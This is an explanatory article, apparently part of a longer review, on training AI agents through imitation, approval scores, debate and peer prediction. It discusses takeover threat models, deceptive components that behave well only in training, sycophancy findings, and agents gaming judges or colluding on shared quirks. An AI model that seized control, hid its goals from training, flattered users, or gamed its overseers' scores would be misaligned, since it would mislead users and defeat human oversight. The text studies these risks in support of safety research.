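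Cohen and Hutter apply similar reasoning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to the worst case, in which an AI system takes control of the world and lets humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans with that control would accept human extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor copy of any human, so training that makes it a better copy also makes this outcome less likely.

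They also reply to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause extinction anyway. Most of these involve some part of the imitator pursuing a goal of its own. For example, a system that predicts people well may need a component that decides what to think about, and this component might try to seize the world's computers to improve the system's predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component's choices have only affected a calculation inside the machine. The simplest accurate model of their effects therefore leaves out the outside world, and a component that relies on this model has no reason to plan to control that world.

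Another argument is that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" is a simpler rule than "achieve the goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule by mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell human planning from optimal planning. Even very thorough people don't take over the world to make sure they finish a task.

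Cohen and Hutter discuss at greatest length an argument about a component that imitates well during training, so that training leaves it alone, and pursues its own goal afterwards. During training, this component would only endorse the output of whichever part does the imitating, which they remark a rock could do. Training would therefore tend to gradually remove the component or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

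It is less clear how much of this reassurance extends to agreement rewards. Cohen and Hutter discuss supervised learning from human data. They point out that the best-known argument about deceptive components was originally about agents that learn by policy gradients, which is also how agents usually learn from an agreement reward. An agent that plans for future agreement is even less like an imitator because it is a long-term planner, and Cohen and Hutter consider the risk from competent long-term planners serious. The reassurance also depends on the advisor being human, since a copy of an AI advisor is only as safe as the original.

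Another gap appears when developers run many copies of the agent. No person has ever taken control of the world, but people have never been able to work as thousands of fast copies of themselves. Each copy might behave like a person at every step while the group did something no person has done.

### What foresight costs

Critics of myopic training argue that it has major drawbacks and provides less safety than it seems to. A judge who rewards outcomes can, for example, wait for a reply to the agent's email before giving a reward, but a judge who scores the email immediately has to predict the reply. A simple program could reward AlphaGo for winning, whereas scoring each move would have required a judge who already understood why AlphaGo's moves were good. Defenders reply that somebody has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward an action.

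The critics also have a mathematical argument. Let $M(s,a)$ be the judge's score for action *a* in state *s*. An agent that myopically maximises *M* behaves exactly like one that plans ahead to maximise the reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the last term is 0 when the episode ends. Suppose the judge in the accounting example scores each action by the best figure it could lead to, with no discounting. Going right scores 10, and so does choosing y afterwards. The formula gives a reward of 10 − 10 = 0 for going right and 10 for choosing y, which is just the outcome reward. A judge who accurately predicts the accounts but not the fraud therefore teaches the fraud, even though training is myopic.

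The formula gives a different result for an exact-match reward. Before the last step, a match earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a miss earns 0 − 1 = −1. This reward doesn't depend on the payoffs, so an agent that planned ahead to maximise it would still copy the advisor. The critics' argument is therefore a much bigger problem for scores that contain a lot of foresight than for agreement.

The same is true of their argument about manipulation. Imagine an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with a judge who scores each paragraph by how well the finished book should sell. To do this accurately, the judge has to imagine the rest of the book. If the agent plans to include propaganda later, a judge who predicts it in detail is in effect reading it, and might score the opening higher because of it. A vaguer prediction would leave the propaganda out. But a judge who can only predict vaguely can't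 reward plans that depend on details, such as making the right bolts for a rocket months before anyone needs them.

A judge who only recommends the next paragraph doesn't evaluate what the agent's version would achieve, so the agent gains nothing from such a plan. At least one critic accepts this but doubts that pure imitation can compete with other ways of training AI.

Defenders of scoring also reply that a judge's errors tend to be less dangerous than errors in an outcome reward. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action wouldn't have approved of the circling. Both sides agree that myopic training doesn't guarantee an agent that thinks only one step ahead.

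### Ideas the judge doesn't understand

A more recent objection is that approval confines an agent to what its judge understands. Suppose an AI system trying to invent a new kind of nanotechnology considers an idea that relies on concepts the judge has never heard of. The judge can't score the idea without knowing what it means. If the judge rejects everything unfamiliar, the agent will never invent much.

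The number of judgments is also a problem. Even on an ordinary day, a person considers several small plans a second, or millions a year. No developer could hire enough people to score an AI system's plans at that rate, so the system would need a learned model of the judge. That model is most likely to be wrong about ideas unlike any the judge has seen.

A judge less capable than the agent could approve of how the agent works without judging the technical content. A physicist may take pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty, and this can guide their research even if that person knows no physics. So far, this is an analogy with human psychology, not a training method. If the agent's idea of what the judge would admire drifted away from what is good, there might also be no feedback to correct it.

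### How scoring turns back into agreement

A judge who means to score the agent's actions can accidentally reward agreement instead. The easiest way for judges to score an answer is to compare it with their own, and a judge who always does this will mark down better answers for being different.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove how misleading a judge's marks can be when each question has only two possible answers. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and another gets all 100 right. If the judge marks them against its own answers, the first model scores 90, because it shares 80 right answers and 10 wrong ones with the judge. The perfect model scores 80, and a copy of the judge would score 100. Whenever every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge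 does, this marking exactly reverses the models' true order.

The effect is weaker when there are more possible answers, since a model and a judge can then give different wrong answers. But when Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models by their agreement with Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the order was still badly wrong, even though Llama 3 had answered 79% of the questions correctly.

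*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) describes this incentive among employees in firms that rely on a manager's subjective evaluation of a worker. Suppose the manager asks a worker what a project will cost and pays more the closer the answer is to the manager's own estimate. This rewards effort, because both of them are estimating the same cost. If the worker knows nothing about the manager's opinion, an honest estimate is also the best guess at the manager's. But suppose the worker's research points to 140, and the manager has mentioned a figure of about 100. The worker then earns more by answering close to 100, and the manager never learns what the research found.

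Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute the need for this trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that in their model a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully.

One precaution in AI training is to hide the judge's opinion from the agent. If the agent can predict that opinion only by working out the truth, it has no better strategy than honesty. Hiding it is difficult with language models, because they have read an enormous amount of human opinion and can often guess what somebody thinks from the wording of their question.

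An advisor may distort its advice even if it wants nearly the same things as the person it advises. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) describes an agent who knows how good several projects are and recommends one to a principal, who can also reject them all. Because the agent ignores what the principal gains by rejecting them, it leans towards projects that look better to the principal, even when another would benefit both of them more. An AI system whose reward depended on the judge accepting its plan would have a similar reason to propose plans that are easy to like.

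### Sycophancy in language models

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which 11 models, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Since the two sides disagree, these models were responding to the user more than to the facts of the dispute.

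People seem to like being agreed with. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on sycophancy, describes an experiment with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026. People who talked with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

If people give higher scores to answers that agree with them, training on those scores could make a model more sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and it may learn to score agreement highly. Optimising a model against this reward model then makes it more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are more common among its high-scoring answers than among its answers in general.

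However, recent measurements suggest that preferences are only a small part of the cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models after each stage of training. Preference training left one model, SmolLM3, no more likely to agree with users' opinions than before. It raised another model's rate of agreement, Tülu 3's, by 7.2 percentage points, but most of that model's increase had come earlier, when it learned from example answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A judge who stopped favouring agreement would therefore remove one source of sycophancy but leave whatever the model had learned by imitation.

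### Judges that couldn't have answered the question

Scores can raise the ceiling only if the judge can recognise good answers that they couldn't have given, and language models often can't. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions and marked 1,200 answers from language models to these and other questions. When language models marked the answers without help, they agreed closely with the professionals only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. Giving them an expert's answer for comparison largely solved the problem. But this requires someone who knows the answer, and that expert's knowledge may then set the ceiling instead of the judge's.

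Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much worse a judge does when it could not have repaired an answer unaided. They took answers from a strong model and had another model insert a fault into each, such as the wrong programming library or a reversed cause and effect. A small model then tried to repair each answer, once with feedback about the fault and once without. They kept the cases where the repair succeeded only with feedback, so that one version was clearly better, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the two. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the fault unaided, and 72.2% when it would have needed the feedback.

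The gap of 15.5 points shows that not knowing the answer makes a judge worse. But 72.2% is still well above half, so the judge often recognised a correction that it couldn't have made, which means its scores contained information missing from its recommendations.

The results for complaints from real conversations were less encouraging. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the version that fixed the problem in only 54% of cases when the small model wrote the repairs, and in 34% when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them. These figures are less reliable because the automatic test of whether a version had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators.

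A judge may mark answers by its own beliefs even when it is given a reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked language models to mark answers by comparing them with a reference. They then replaced the reference with an incorrect one, which the judges were still supposed to follow. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. Accuracy hardly changed when the new reference was something the judge already believed.

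This matters for rewards based on agreement in meaning, because a language model usually decides whether the agent's answer matches the advisor's. If that model grades by its own beliefs, the agent learns to agree with it instead of with the advisor. Newer judges seem much less prone to this, as GPT-5's accuracy on the same questions fell by only 2.3 points.

### When checking is easier than recommending

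In some tasks, a judge can check an answer that it couldn't come close to producing. Suppose an agent tries to prove a mathematical conjecture that the judge has no idea how to prove. The judge can't recommend any steps, so an agreement reward would be useless. But the agent can write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The judge then only has to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture.

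Judges of long-term strategy have no such check. It may take twenty years to find out whether a government was right to support a new industry, and even then nobody will know how the alternative would have gone. A judge comparing two strategies has to rely on much the same reasoning they would use to recommend one. Training an agent on the judge's scores may therefore make it only slightly better than the judge's own recommendations.

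Between these extremes, how often the judge accepts bad ideas matters most. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's ideas is excellent, and the judge accepts 90% of the excellent ideas and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 ideas, the judge accepts 90 excellent ones and 999 others, so only about 8% of the rewards go to excellent ideas. If the judge accepted just 1 in 100,000 of the others, about 99% of the rewards would go to excellent ideas. A judge who is right 99% of the time may therefore be a poor guide to rare, excellent ideas, while a proof checker is a very good one. Training makes the problem with a careless judge worse, because the agent learns to produce more of whatever the judge accepts.

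### Helping the judge

When a task has no reliable check, a judge may still give better scores with help. Iterated amplification, for instance, gives the judge copies of the agent as assistants. A simpler kind of help is a *critique*, in which another model points out a possible fault and the judge only has to decide whether it is real.

The repairs in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study suggest how much such a pointer can help. On the answers with inserted faults, feedback raised the small model's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9% and the larger model's from 86.3% to 95.6%. The weaker model gained far more, which is promising for weak judges. But this feedback came from the same model that had inserted the fault, so the critic had exact information about what was wrong. A real critic can miss faults or make them up. The feedback also went to the models making the repairs, and judges who hadn't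 seen it often preferred the worse version.

In *debate*, two agents defend different answers and earn a reward for convincing the judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Suppose the agents disagree about the result of a calculation with 64 steps, and the judge has time to check only one. The judge asks both agents for the value after step 32. If their values agree, the dispute begins in the second half of the calculation, and if they differ, it begins in the first half. Six such questions narrow the dispute to one step. The judge checks that step, and the agent that got it wrong loses.

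A judge can thus settle a question that would have taken 64 times as much work to answer. In effect, the judge and one agent oversee the other agent, and together they may be more capable than it, even if the judge alone is not. However, this works only if the argument divides into small steps, each with a clear answer. Arguments about strategy rarely do, so the more persuasive agent may win even if it is wrong.

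Help from a machine can also replace the judge's own opinion. According to *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people who see a machine's verdict before forming their own usually go along with it even when it is wrong, especially if they are under time pressure. To avoid this, the judge could write down what seems good or bad about the agent's answer before looking at the machine's verdict. This would be safer than starting by writing their own answer, because they may then mark the agent on how closely its answer matches theirs, like the manager who wanted an estimate of 100.

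*Peer prediction* is meant to reward honest reports when no judge knows the truth, by comparing several agents' reports. Suppose two agents decide whether each claim in a long list is true. Half the claims are true, and agents that try to answer honestly are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A simple reward for agreement would be highest if both agents always answered "true", much as training on majority votes can collapse into a single answer.

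One peer-prediction rule gives an agent 1 point if its answer matches another agent's answer to the same claim, and subtracts 1 point if it matches that agent's answer to a randomly chosen different claim. Honest agents match 68% of the time on the same claim and 50% on different claims, so they average 0.18 points. Agents that always answer "true" match in both comparisons, so they earn 0.

The rule doesn't guarantee honesty, though. If half the claims have an even number of words and both agents answer "true" for exactly those claims, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, well above what they would earn by answering honestly. The rule rewards any information the agents share, whether that is knowledge of the truth or a quirk they picked up from the same training data.

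A developer who wants to know whether any of this help works needs some correct answers to compare the judge's scores with. Dorner and colleagues studied how far those scores can reduce the number of correct answers needed. The developer can use a small set of correct answers to estimate the judge's bias, then correct for it across a much larger set of scores. But when each answer is either right or wrong and the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, this correction can at most halve the number needed, for example from 1,000 to 500. The savings can be larger if judging an answer is much easier than producing it.
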